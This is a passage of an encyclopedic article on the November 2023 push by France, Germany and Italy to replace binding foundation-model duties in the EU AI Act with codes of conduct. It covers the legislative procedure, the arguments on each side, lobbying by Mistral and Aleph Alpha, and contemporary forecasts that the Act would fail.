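# The 2023 Franco-German-Italian push against foundation model rules in the EU AI Act, and the forecasts that the rules would fall

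## What was being negotiated in the autumn of 2023

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and the final text appeared in the EU's Official Journal in July 2024. In between, the European Parliament and member state governments argued over its contents. One of the hardest arguments came near the end and concerned foundation models, which are large AI models, trained on broad data, on which other companies can build many applications. One example is GPT-4, on which the American company OpenAI built its chatbot ChatGPT.

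In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy asked for codes of conduct instead of binding duties for foundation models. The request caused alarm, and many observers expected the model rules, or the whole Act, to collapse. The negotiators nevertheless reached a deal on 8 December 2023 that kept binding rules. The Commission's original text had hardly mentioned these models, and the rules for them were added later in the drafting.

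### A law about uses

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) sorted uses of AI into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. It banned practices at the unacceptable level, such as certain kinds of social scoring. Systems for high-risk uses, such as hiring, had to meet mandatory requirements. Limited-risk systems faced only transparency rules, and minimal-risk systems had no specific duties. The Commission estimated that between 5% and 15% of AI applications would count as high-risk.

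Most of the duties fell on the provider of the finished AI system, much as product safety law places them on the manufacturer. Kutterer (2024) points out in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* that the proposal dealt with suppliers of parts in recital 60, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. The recital listed "pre-trained models" alongside software tools and network services, and asked their suppliers only to cooperate, "as appropriate", with the companies that used them. On Kutterer's account, the Commission was thinking of narrow models, each trained for one task such as classifying images, and assumed that anyone building a high-risk system would get the necessary information from the supplier.

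This assumption is reasonable for a model with a single use, since the buyer knows the use and can ask the right questions. It works much less well for a model that can draft contracts, write code and screen job applicants. The basic difficulty, as Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) note in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, is that risk categories depend on purpose, and a general-purpose model has no particular purpose.

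### Two answers to the gap

The member states began working on general-purpose AI before most of the public had heard of it. They did so in the Council of the EU, where national governments sit and one state at a time holds the presidency and steers the drafting. Slovenia, which held it in late 2021, added an article that left general-purpose AI outside the Act by default. According to Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, obligations would arise only when somebody sold or used such a system for an application that the Act covered. In the first half of 2022, the French presidency instead wrote a new title that extended some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose AI systems (GPAI systems), meaning usable products with many possible purposes, if they might be used in high-risk settings. A French presidency therefore wrote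 the first such duties into the Council's drafts, less than two years before France objected to duties on models.

The Czech presidency brought the governments to a common position on 6 December 2022. *Council of EU* (2022), the Council's press release on the vote, explained that certain high-risk requirements would apply to GPAI systems, but not directly. The Commission would first have to specify how they should apply in an implementing act, a follow-up rule that it adopts under powers granted by the main law. Before doing so, it would have to hold a consultation, carry out a detailed impact assessment, and take account of technical feasibility and market developments.

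Kutterer interprets this postponement as a way to avoid a clash between governments whose views were already diverging. If so, the quarrel of November 2023 was partly one the Council had put off a year earlier. Kutterer also identifies a loophole in the Council's text: because the duties depended on high-risk uses, a provider could escape them by forbidding those uses in its usage policy.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council settled its position. By January 2023 ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Parliament was moving more slowly and had not yet written its position, and its members used the time to address the new models directly. They adopted their amendments on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

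The important amendment for this dispute was a new Article 28b. In the European Parliament's adopted text, also entitled *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), the article required every provider of a foundation model, before releasing it, to:

- identify, reduce and mitigate the risks that it could reasonably foresee, whether to people's health, safety and basic rights or to democracy, the rule of law and the environment, and document the risks that remained;
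- use only datasets under appropriate data governance, with checks on the suitability of sources and on bias;
- achieve appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity, and assess them by methods such as model evaluation with independent experts;
- apply standards for reducing energy use and waste, once such standards existed, and make consumption measurable;
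- write technical documentation and instructions good enough for companies further down the chain to meet their own duties, and keep the documentation available for ten years;
- run a quality management system;
- register the model in an EU database.

Providers of models for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images, audio or video, had three further duties. They had to meet the Act's transparency rules, so that people would know when a machine had made the content, build in safeguards against illegal output, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. The duties applied whether a company sold its model as a service, embedded it in a product or gave it away under an open-source licence.

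The two institutions disagreed about what to regulate as well as how strictly. According to a Council of the EU document comparing the positions, the Council regulated GPAI systems that might end up in high-risk uses and let the Commission adjust the requirements. Parliament regulated the models themselves, before anyone had built them into a system, and put the requirements in the law. A company might release a large language model but forbid customers to use it for hiring or any other high-risk purpose. If Kutterer is right about the loophole, that company would have no obligations under the Council's GPAI provisions, but Parliament's text would require it to meet all the obligations listed above.

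Parliament's members had placed duties that applied regardless of use in the part of the Act on high-risk uses, which, Kutterer notes, led to inconsistencies. The political groups had also fought over the rules before adopting them. Both sides had room to change their positions, and they did so in the autumn.

### How the two sides had to agree

Parliament and the Council make most EU laws jointly. The European Parliament's *All you need to know about the ordinary legislative procedure* explains that neither can adopt a law without the other, and that both must approve an identical text. The governments therefore could not remove Article 28b by themselves, even if all of them wanted to, and Parliament could not impose it on them.

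Parliament and the Council usually work out an identical text in trilogues, which are informal, closed-door negotiations that include the Commission. The Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure* describes meetings ranging from technical sessions between experts to political negotiations between members of Parliament and ministers or ambassadors. Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act were Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. Spain negotiated for the Council because it held the presidency until the end of 2023.

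A presidency speaks for 27 governments and has to keep their support. Two bodies do most of the preparation. A working party of national experts goes through the technical detail, and Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors, handles the more political questions. An informal deal in a trilogue has no legal force until each institution formally approves it, so a negotiator for the presidency who concedes too much may agree to a text that the governments then reject.

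For a law such as the AI Act, the governments decide by qualified majority. The Council of the EU's *Qualified majority* sets out two conditions, and a text must satisfy both:

- at least 55% of the member states vote in favour, which means 15 of the 27;
- those states together have at least 65% of the EU's population.

States with more than 35% of the population can therefore block a text, but only if there are at least four of them. The campaign group Transport & Environment explains in *New Council voting means Germany not just Europe's reluctant paymaster* that this minimum keeps three big states from blocking a law on their own. France, Germany and Italy so needed at least one more government to vote against the text or abstain, since an abstention counts as a vote against.

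### The October consensus

By October 2023 the negotiators seemed to have found a compromise on foundation models. Gulf News reported before that month's trilogue that they were backing extra constraints for only the biggest systems, to avoid overburdening start-ups. The approach followed the EU's Digital Services Act, which places some duties on all online platforms and the strictest ones on the very largest. The newspaper cited unnamed people close to the talks, who warned that the understanding was preliminary and had not yet been written into a draft.

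Foundation models were one of several open questions. Tudorache told Euronews (2023) on the eve of the meeting that three major blocks remained, and he first named the exemptions the Council was seeking. Parliament also wanted a complete ban on live facial recognition in public, which many governments refused to accept.

The trilogue took place on 24 October. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German member of Parliament Axel Voss and a close participant in the talks, described it shortly afterwards at a conference of the privacy professionals' association IAPP. According to the IAPP's *EU AI Act negotiations face tight timeline ahead of EU elections* (2023), he said that there was agreement on a "two-tiered approach" to foundation models, with "very basic obligations". Kohn and van Neerven write more cautiously that an agreement appeared likely. Either way, Parliament no longer insisted on one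 full set of duties for every foundation model, and the stricter duties would fall mainly on a few leading companies, most of them outside Europe.

Spain turned the idea into a draft dated 5 November. All providers of foundation models would have to document what their models could and could not do and show that they complied with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also have to register them, assess their systemic risks (large-scale risks to society) and submit to audits. The Council and Parliament still disagreed about how to identify the most powerful models. The Council wanted the Commission to set the criteria within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, while Parliament thought the criteria were too important to leave out of the law.

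### A deadline nobody had written down

The negotiators set their next political meeting for 6 December. Agence Europe's *Despite progress on foundation models, negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament* reported that they hoped it would be the last. The AI Act was at first reading, a stage of EU lawmaking that has no time limit, but the negotiators were under pressure from the European elections of June 2024, after which there would be a new Parliament and, later, a new Commission.

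Parliament's last session before the June elections was due to end on 25 April, so a final vote had to happen by then. Before the vote, translators had to put a very long text into the EU's official languages, and lawyer-linguists had to check that every version had the same legal meaning. Zenner thought a deal much later than 6 December would leave too little time for this.

A deal was still possible for a short time after 6 December. Zenner mentioned the first week of February as the last scheduled date for trilogue negotiations, and Kohn and van Neerven likewise put the real limit at around February 2024. But extending the talks would be awkward because Spain would hand the presidency to Belgium in January. If the talks missed the February window as well, Zenner expected the law to slip to early 2025.

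### The breakdown of 9 and 10 November

Parliament's negotiators had agreed on two tiers with the Spanish presidency, which was acting for the governments, but the governments themselves had yet to accept the written version. At a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working party on 9 November, within days of the Spanish draft, several member states objected to any rules for foundation models. France and Germany were among them, and Kohn and van Neerven also name Italy.

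On 10 November the Council's and Parliament's teams met for a technical session. France, Germany and other large countries wanted the tiered approach withdrawn, and Parliament's representatives walked out, as the IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* recounts. They reportedly ended the session two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. (Kohn and van Neerven run the two meetings together under 9 November.)

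According to *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*, Mangin's report for the news service Agence Europe, the objection was that the law should follow the level of risk posed by AI systems, not by the models underneath them. This was close to the Commission's starting point in 2021. Because it rejected the whole idea of model rules, the objection was much harder to settle than a dispute over thresholds or audits.

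Negotiators were still making progress on the rest of the Act. Mangin lists the duties of providers of high-risk systems, the penalties and the "regulatory sandboxes" for supervised testing among the points the two sides had agreed on. They had planned seven more technical meetings between 14 November and 4 December. On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper asking for a code of conduct for foundation models in place of rules in the Act, as Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported.

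## The case France, Germany and Italy made for self-regulation

Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* was a non-paper, an informal document with no legal status that governments circulate to influence a negotiation. The three governments endorsed the AI Act as a whole and welcomed Spain's efforts to find a compromise. They wanted a law under which "European players can emerge" in a global race. But their proposal for foundation models was very different from the Spanish draft of two weeks earlier. An unnamed Parliament official called the paper "a declaration of war", according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023).

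### What the three governments proposed

The three governments argued that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". They therefore distinguished foundation models from the general-purpose AI (GPAI) systems built on them, and accepted rules for the systems. Under this approach, the law could cover a chatbot that a bank uses to assess loan applications, but not the language model inside it.

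The governments opposed what they called "un-tested norms" for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in the meantime. The codes could follow the principles on advanced AI that the G7 countries had agreed in their Hiroshima process, as well as Article 69 of the draft Act, which encouraged voluntary codes for AI outside the high-risk category. The codes' purpose would be to protect models against abuse and to pass information from a model's developer to the companies that build on it.

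The governments also opposed a two-tier approach, which was the core of the October compromise. They gave no reason in the paper, but *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on the future of AI regulation*, a Reuters report published by Euronews, gives one. If the rules bound only the large and mostly American providers, customers might trust the smaller European ones less. Binding everyone would give young firms the same duties as Google, which is compatible with the plea to spare those firms only if the duties are light for all. The governments did propose very light ones.

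The main duty was to publish a model card, a short document that describes a model to the people who may use it. Google researchers introduced such cards in 2019, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act*, a reply to the three governments from a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Every foundation model would need a card explaining how it works, what it can do and where its limits lie. As examples of current practice, the governments listed:

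- the number of parameters, which are the values a model learns in training and a rough measure of its size;
- the intended use and potential limitations;
- the results of studies on bias;
- red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

An AI governance body could help develop guidelines and check how developers applied model cards. Companies would have an easy way to report breaches to this body, which should make suspected violations public. The wording is firmer for developers, who "would have to" define model cards, than for the body, which "could" check them.

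There would be no sanctions at first. The governments were willing to consider them later, on these conditions:

- an observation period had passed (they did not propose a length);
- others had repeatedly observed and reported breaches of the code's transparency requirements;
- the developers had failed to correct them;
- an impact assessment had examined the failures and how best to address them.

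Even then, the text says only that a sanction system "could" follow. The conditions for sanctions also mention only transparency, so on a literal reading, a developer that published an honest model card for a badly secured model would have done nothing that counted towards sanctions.

### What "mandatory" meant

Reuters described the commitments as voluntary but binding on the companies that signed up to them. In their joint paper, however, the three governments wrote that defining a model card and making it available for each foundation model "constitutes the mandatory element of this self-regulation". Under that wording, every developer would have to provide at least a model card, whereas under Reuters' description a developer could avoid every duty by not signing up.

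So the governments wanted a compulsory card but prescribed little of its content. It had to "address some level of transparency and security", and best practices among developers would settle the rest. The governments also left open whether the AI Act itself or a code would require the card. If the Act did, developers would have a legal duty much like the documentation duty in the lower tier of the Spanish draft, but without a penalty. If a code did, it is hard to see what obligation a developer outside the code would have.

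Paul Keller and Zuzanna Warso called "mandatory self-regulation" an oxymoron in Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023). This seems slightly overstated, since a law can require an industry to write and follow a code while letting it decide the details. The proposal's weakness was that its obligation would be unenforceable for an unknown period. Harry Borovick, a lawyer at the legal software company Luminance, made the same complaint in ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*, saying that the agreement had "little teeth".

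Axel Voss, the German conservative whom Zenner advised, criticized the proposal on different grounds, arguing that even a minimum standard of self-regulation would need the same duties that Parliament was asking for. The texts partly support him. The model cards would cover capabilities, limits, bias and security testing, as would Parliament's Article 28b. But Article 28b also required a quality management system, registration in an EU database and work on energy use, none of which the governments asked for.

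Voss's point fits better with Parliament's position by late November. Open Future reports that Parliament's negotiators then wanted basic technical transparency for all general-purpose models, and further binding duties, such as internal testing, cybersecurity and environmental standards, only for models that posed systemic risks. The two sides therefore wanted most developers to disclose fairly similar things, but disagreed about whether disclosure should be enforceable. They were still far apart on the most powerful models.

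### Whether the risk lies in the use

The governments had a better case for regulating uses than some of their critics acknowledged. The same language model can suggest names for a cat and rank job applicants, but only the second use can affect whether someone gets a job. Duties on the model would apply in both cases, and a developer who does not know how the model will be used can only guess at much of the risk.

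Industry supplied the most detailed version of this argument. In *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, a position paper from October 2023, Google argued that training compute, measured as the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, is a poor guide to danger. It gave the example of two models trained with the same number of FLOP, where one developer checks the data for bias and keeps testing the model while the other does much less. A compute threshold treats the two models alike. Google also called the number of users a poor guide, since a model with few users can do great damage if those users make decisions in a critical sector.

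These are good objections to particular thresholds, but they do not show that risk arises only in use. Google itself wrote that the presence of harmful capabilities drives risk, and a capability is a property of the model. If lawmakers insisted on an extra tier, Google wanted them to base it on measured performance, much as crash tests assess cars, and to leave the details to voluntary codes. Google was arguing about how to identify dangerous models, while the three governments rejected tiers altogether.

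Cédric O, a former French minister and co-founder of the Paris start-up Mistral AI, put the case more simply in 2026, when a French National Assembly committee questioned him under oath. He said that hammers are not regulated, but hitting someone with one is forbidden (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 45*, 2026). The committee's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, replied that a hammer does not decide where to strike.

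The Future of Life Institute had already given a fuller answer to the hammer comparison in 2023. Developers choose the data and design of a model, and these choices affect every product built on it. The institute argued that if the training data contain biases, discriminatory outputs will increase whatever the product's maker does. That is somewhat overstated, because the maker can filter outputs or train the model further, though it knows less about the model than the original developer does. The institute's other example is harder to rebut. A model that can explain how to make malware or spread a pathogen is dangerous even if every company building on it has an innocent purpose, because users can still misuse it.

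Amnesty International objected on broader grounds. Its secretary general, Agnès Callamard, called "innovation versus regulation" a false dichotomy that technology companies had promoted for years to escape accountability (*EU*, 2023). The harms she listed, in mass surveillance, policing, welfare and border control, come from particular uses of AI, which the three governments were willing to regulate. Her statement is a good argument for passing the AI Act but does little to show that the Act needed rules for foundation models.

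### Rules for a fast-moving technology

The governments' phrase "un-tested norms" suggested a second argument, that fixed duties would become outdated. Google developed this argument too, warning that any tools for measuring capability that lawmakers wrote into the Act would soon be out of date. Red-teaming had no settled standards, and there might be too few qualified people to do it. The three governments preferred European technical standards, which experts can revise more easily than a law.

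The Commission's 2021 text gave the three governments' case some support, since ChatGPT had made it outdated within two years. But it became outdated because it regulated uses of AI, and a law that placed a few general duties on developers might have lasted longer.

A law can also combine binding duties with flexible details. Parliament's text required "appropriate" levels of safety and cybersecurity but left much of the method open. On 15 November, three days before the joint paper, Benifei told Agence Europe that negotiators could break the deadlock by leaving the matter to a future AI body and to implementing acts, although he did not want to delegate it. Implementing acts are easier to change than the law itself, and companies still have to obey them.

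A voluntary code, by contrast, binds companies only as long as they choose to stay in it. The Future of Life Institute pointed to X, formerly Twitter, which had left the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation, and the Commission could not stop it. In Brussels Signal's *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on AI rules*, Sergey Lagodinsky, who followed the Act for Parliament's Greens, objected that self-regulation did not do enough to address the concerns about such high-impact systems. He also wanted the technology to have room to develop in Europe and thought Parliament's proposal provided it.

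### Who would carry the cost

The third argument was that compliance requires lawyers and documentation staff, whose cost is a much heavier burden for a company with twenty employees than for Google. Stability AI's *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act* argues that the duties in Parliament's draft might be feasible for a sophisticated company with a well-resourced compliance department, but that the draft treated a powerful new model and a small improvement to an existing one identically. ITPro reported that O went further, warning that the Act could kill Mistral.

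Digital industry groups from across Europe backed the push in DIGITALEUROPE's *Let’s give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), published five days after the joint paper. They supported limiting the rules for foundation models to transparency standards, and cited Commission data suggesting that a firm with 50 employees could face compliance costs of well over €300,000 for one AI-enabled product on the market. That figure does not directly measure the cost of developing a foundation model. If anything, it is a reason to worry about the firms that build products, which the three governments intended to keep regulating.

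The cost argument is strong against Parliament's Article 28b but much weaker against the Spanish draft, which reserved the expensive duties for the most powerful models. A young company that hoped to build such a model one day would probably have raised enough money by then to pay for some compliance staff. O conceded something close to this in 2026, when he told the Assembly that the rules were a problem for small firms starting out in AI but not for a company as well funded as Mistral.

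Critics also argued that the proposal would shift costs to smaller firms. Suppose a company with fifteen employees builds recruitment software on an American language model. Hiring is a high-risk use, so the company has to meet the Act's requirements on matters such as data and accuracy, and for that it needs to know a good deal about the model. Under the joint paper it could read the model card, but if the card left something out, the company could only ask for more or report a breach. A large provider would have little reason to help a small customer. The Centre for Future Generations' *Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future* calls the result a paradox, in which the companies able to build the riskiest AI are the least regulated.

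The European DIGITAL SME Alliance represents more than 45,000 small and medium-sized firms. In *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*, it welcomed deregulation for start-ups and medium-sized companies that develop foundation models. But it wanted regulation for the dominant providers, which it said would otherwise shift the responsibility for compliance to the firms that use their models. It called for third-party assessments of these providers and suggested identifying them by computing power, number of end users and number of business users.

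The Future of Life Institute and the Centre for Future Generations both counted the Alliance on their side, and they were right about its position on the downstream burden. But its president, Oliver Grün, also said that "essentially, we should only regulate applications on a risk basis", with an exception for models that dominate the market. The Alliance accepted most of the three governments' reasoning, yet its position still amounted to two tiers. This suggests that concern for small European firms did not require opposing tiers, and could be a reason to support them.

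### The lobbying by Mistral and Aleph Alpha

Two European start-ups that built foundation models, Mistral (founded in April 2023) and Aleph Alpha (based in Heidelberg), had a direct interest in the outcome. Much of the public record of their lobbying was compiled by three campaign groups: the Observatoire des Multinationales in France, LobbyControl in Germany and Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) in Brussels. The groups presented their findings together on 12 March 2024, a day before Parliament's final vote on the Act. All three are critical of corporate lobbying, so it helps to separate the meetings they documented from the influence they inferred.

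O was Mistral's link to the French state. He advised the president and prime minister on the digital economy from 2017 to 2019, then served as secretary of state for digital affairs until May 2022. Through his consulting company, he was a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral, and he advised it on public affairs until February 2024. Bram Vranken, a researcher at Corporate Europe Observatory, writes in Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* that Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels in the summer of 2023, with O in charge of EU relations. O also helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty.

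Mistral had only 22 employees, but its representatives met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, little more than two months after the company was founded. In September 2023 the French government set up a committee on generative AI whose members included O, Mistral chief executive Arthur Mensch, and representatives of Google and Meta. Corporate Europe Observatory adds that France's transparency authority had forbidden O to lobby his former colleagues in government, and that French senators criticised his conflict of interest. It does not document a breach of the ban.

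Aleph Alpha had similar access in Berlin. Between June and November 2023 it had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries, the senior officials directly below ministers. Those it met included Chancellor Olaf Scholz, the economy minister, Robert Habeck, and the digital minister, Volker Wissing. The company's founder, Jonas Andrulis, also attended the cabinet's retreat at Meseberg in August. LobbyControl obtained papers in which Aleph Alpha insisted that the law should regulate only the applications of AI models. In November, Wissing likewise told Reuters that Germany had to regulate applications and not the technology to "play in the top AI league worldwide".

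Aleph Alpha gained this access without a large lobbying operation. In the German parliament's lobby register, it declared lobbying expenses of between €30,001 and €40,000 for 2023, and about a third of one full-time post (Deutscher Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2025). Ministers had their own reasons to meet the company. In April 2023, an internal memo at the economy ministry recommended making the ministry "visible" in AI because the media were covering the technology so widely.

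Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the two start-ups "tipped the scales". A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, also attributed the joint position to pressure from them. The evidence shows that the start-ups had excellent access to the governments and made very similar arguments, but it is less clear who persuaded whom. The Commission's 2021 proposal had already focused on regulating uses of AI, and Google and the trade associations were also defending that approach. Haziyev (2025), in *Negotiating the EU AI Act*, traces France's position to its centralised state and its wish for strategic autonomy, and finds Germany more concerned with legal clarity and proportionate rules. Italy also signed the paper, but the campaign groups named no Italian company in a comparable role. Lobbying probably strengthened a preference that the French and German governments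 already had, and helped to turn it into outright opposition to model rules.

The firms saw themselves as weaker than the large technology companies. In Bloomberg Law's *Aleph Alpha CEO Warns Big Tech May Use Dominance to Control AI* (2024), Andrulis warned that those companies could come to dominate AI, and he wanted policymakers to support smaller ones. He thought the Act might divert founders' energy from innovation to compliance.

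Corporate Europe Observatory quotes O at a conference in New York in 2022, while he was still a minister, calling for more regulation of AI even if Europe's framework then differed from America's. He later told the Assemblée nationale that his views had not changed "one iota". He opposed regulation of the technology itself, which he dated to September 2023, although Parliament had adopted its duties for foundation models that June. He still favoured strict rules for risky uses, and regretted the delay to the Act's high-risk duties, including those for AI products for children, which his new company makes. A person can consistently want more rules for uses and none for models, so the 2022 quotation does not by itself prove that he changed his mind.

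### The Microsoft deal and the European champions

In February 2024, about two months after the political agreement on the Act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. Mistral was to train and distribute its models on Microsoft's servers. The deal embarrassed those who had defended Mistral as Europe's alternative to the American companies. Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying, and the Commission said it would look at the partnership under competition law.

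Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that the talks with Mistral had taken "some months of work". Bertuzzi (2024), in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*, concludes from this that Mistral was negotiating with Microsoft while it lobbied to soften the Act. Bertuzzi had earlier reported that many people involved in the negotiations on the Act noticed the big American companies lobbying less towards the end. Microsoft may have coordinated with Mistral, or it may equally have kept quiet because it saw a French start-up making the same case to a friendlier audience. The overlap in dates does not show which explanation is right.

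The deal counts against the "European champions" argument if the aim was independence from American infrastructure, since Mistral turned to an American company for computing power and distribution within a year of its founding. It shows little if the aim was a European company that owns its models and can compete, because €15 million was a small addition to the several hundred million euros Mistral had already raised. Mensch defended a version of this second aim in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026). He said Europe could not compete without depending on foreign suppliers, but could strengthen its position towards them by exporting its own technology.

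Mistral grew into a substantial company, with 1,000 employees and a valuation of €12 billion by May 2026. According to Fortune's *Mistral’s secret powerbroker keeps Europe’s AI hopes alive* (2025), well-financed start-ups in Germany and the UK had already faltered or stopped making major models by January 2025. Chatelain told O that she was pleased the Act had not prevented Mistral from developing. O replied that Mistral was older than the Act, and asked whether anyone could have founded it afterwards. That is a fair question, and Mistral's success does not settle it. But O thought the main obstacle for European technology companies was financing, not regulation, and said financing would remain a problem even in a perfectly favourable environment.

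## The forecast that the model rules, or the whole Act, would fall

Parliament's negotiators walked out on 10 November 2023, and the joint paper from Paris, Berlin and Rome followed eight days later. In the weeks before the trilogue of 6 December, journalists, analysts and people inside the talks made many gloomy statements about the AI Act. They were gloomy about different things, though, and much of the coverage ran three claims together:

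- the Act would fail, or at least slip past the European elections of June 2024;
- the Act would pass in time, but without binding rules for foundation models;
- the Act would pass in time with binding rules for these models, but weaker ones.

At most one of these could come true, and evidence for one could count against another. For example, TIME's *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members* reported that Axel Voss wrote on X that Parliament could not accept the three governments' proposal. Because the Council could not adopt the Act without Parliament, this made it more likely that the whole Act would fail and less likely that it would pass without model rules.

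### Failure or delay

Kai Zenner, Voss's adviser, gave the most precise forecast of failure. He told the IAPP on 15 November that when Parliament's team left the room five days earlier, he would have given the Act "maybe 0% or 10% chance" of passing. By the time of the interview, his estimate was back to 50-50.

Both figures concern whether the Act would pass before the elections and the change of Commission, not whether it would contain rules for foundation models, so they shouldn't be read as a forecast that the three governments would win. His 50% covered every version of the Act that might pass, from Parliament's preferred text to one with no model rules. If he had thought that an Act that passed had a one in five chance of lacking binding model rules, his probability would have been 10% for an Act without them and 40% for an Act with them.

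The lower figure also deserves less weight than the higher one. Zenner gave it from memory, after he had abandoned it, to convey how bad things had looked. The IAPP's wording, that he was "back to" even odds, suggests that he had also put the odds at about even before the walkout, when the calendar was already tight. If so, the breakdown lowered his estimate sharply, but only for a few days.

Other early reactions did not include numerical odds. After news of the breakdown, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, wrote in *Crisis point in AI?* that the draft Act was "in serious jeopardy". Officials who spoke to Euractiv described the moment as "now or never". Politico suggested that the three governments' "power grab" could end progress on the Act altogether, according to GZERO Media's *EU AI regulation efforts hit a snag*.

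By late November, forecasters mostly expected delay rather than collapse. Nick Reiners, an analyst at the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that the dispute made an agreement by 6 December unlikely, but he saw strong political will on both sides to reach a compromise before the elections. In a 27 November commentary, *Last minute national objections to the EU’s AI Act are a mistake*, Sayeedi (2023) wrote that the walkout was "likely further delaying" the Act.

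On the same day, Meyer (2023) wrote in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, a newsletter for Fortune, that the chances of a slip into 2024 were "pretty high". His reasons were that the Commission had just proposed a compromise that was "weak sauce" compared with what Parliament wanted, and that the elections would leave little time in the new year to find a better one.

The talks could have slipped into 2024 without putting the Act in serious trouble, as long as they produced a deal by about February. Reiners could therefore have been right about 6 December and the Act could still have passed before the elections. Meyer's headline put the EU's whole ambition "in serious doubt", which was much more pessimistic than his actual forecast. Zenner gave a probability that the Act would miss the elections, but Reiners, Sayeedi and Meyer did not.

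### An Act without binding model rules

It is much harder to find a clear prediction that the three governments would win, meaning that the Act would pass on time with no binding duties on models. Someone may well have made one in private or on social media. Several statements in the published articles and commentaries come close, but none fully matches that prediction.

On 21 November, in *AI Act* (2023), the German news service Table.Media called it "foreseeable" that the Council would have no qualified majority for statutory rules on foundation models. This forecast covered only the Council, and an Act without such rules would also have needed a majority in Parliament, where Table.Media reported that the three governments' proposal had met with rejection. It concluded that an agreement would now be "very difficult", so its forecast is closer to predicting that the whole Act would fail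 than that it would pass without model rules.

Better evidence came on 27 November, when the two teams held another technical meeting. According to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*, the Spanish presidency made clear that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct. Only three weeks earlier, it had drafted binding duties with audits for the most powerful models. Parliament's negotiators would accept a code only alongside binding duties.

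Spain's position on Monday 27 November was a poor guide to what it might offer on 6 December, because its instructions were about to change. The Spanish presidency was seeking a revised mandate from the ambassadors in Coreper, and Davies (2023) reported in *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists* that they would discuss the part on foundation models on Friday 1 December. Anyone who looked only at the Council that Monday could still reasonably have expected the codes to prevail.

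Two headlines also pointed towards an Act without model rules. On 16 November Bloomberg published a newsletter by its reporter Jillian Deutsch titled "EU AI Act Under Strain as ChatGPT Could Be Exempt", which Sayeedi lists among his references. "Could" makes this a possibility rather than a prediction. The headline also fits poorly with the three governments' proposal two days later, which, as Meyer explained, would have covered ChatGPT, the application, and exempted GPT-4, the model underneath it.

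The other, blunter headline appeared in the first days of December, when John Naughton, a columnist for the British newspaper The Observer, published *Europe’s AI crackdown looks doomed to be felled by Silicon Valley lobbying*. The line below the title says that the bill "seems already to have been nobbled", or tampered with, by the big American companies. This comes closest to a flat prediction of defeat, but it is too vague to assign to one claim, because a "felled" crackdown could be an Act that fails or an Act that passes without any force. Within a week, *Here’s how the EU will regulate AI tools like OpenAI’s ChatGPT* (Deutsch, 2023) reported a preliminary deal that would limit how the model behind ChatGPT could operate.

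Some of those who stood to gain thought the debate was shifting in their favour. Mistral's Arthur Mensch told TIME that regulating foundation models made no sense and that he was happy to see regulators "now realising it", but he made no prediction about the final text.

One likely reason the forecast was so rare is that it could come true only if the governments held firm and Parliament gave in. People who followed the talks had heard members of Parliament refuse to give in even before the joint paper. On 14 November Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member, told TIME that the Council seemed to want "basically nothing" for smaller models and perhaps transparency for bigger ones. She called this "an absolute no go".

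### An Act with weaker rules

TIME itself forecast on 22 November that a key part of the Act "could be watered down". Its main evidence was a compromise text that the Commission had presented on 19 November, a day after the joint paper. Members of Parliament and senior officials from the Commission and the Council discussed the text on 21 November. They reached no formal agreement, but two officials who were present expected further talks to centre on the text.

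Accounts differ on how weak the text was. TIME reported that it kept two tiers, but that the upper one added only a non-binding code of conduct. Kohn and van Neerven describe a somewhat stricter text, in which every provider of a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model, the new name for a foundation model, would have to document in a model card how the model worked. Providers of models with systemic risk, which the Commission would at first identify by computing power, would have further monitoring obligations. The non-binding codes would give practical guidance on meeting these duties. Kohn and van Neerven add that the text did not mention sanctions.

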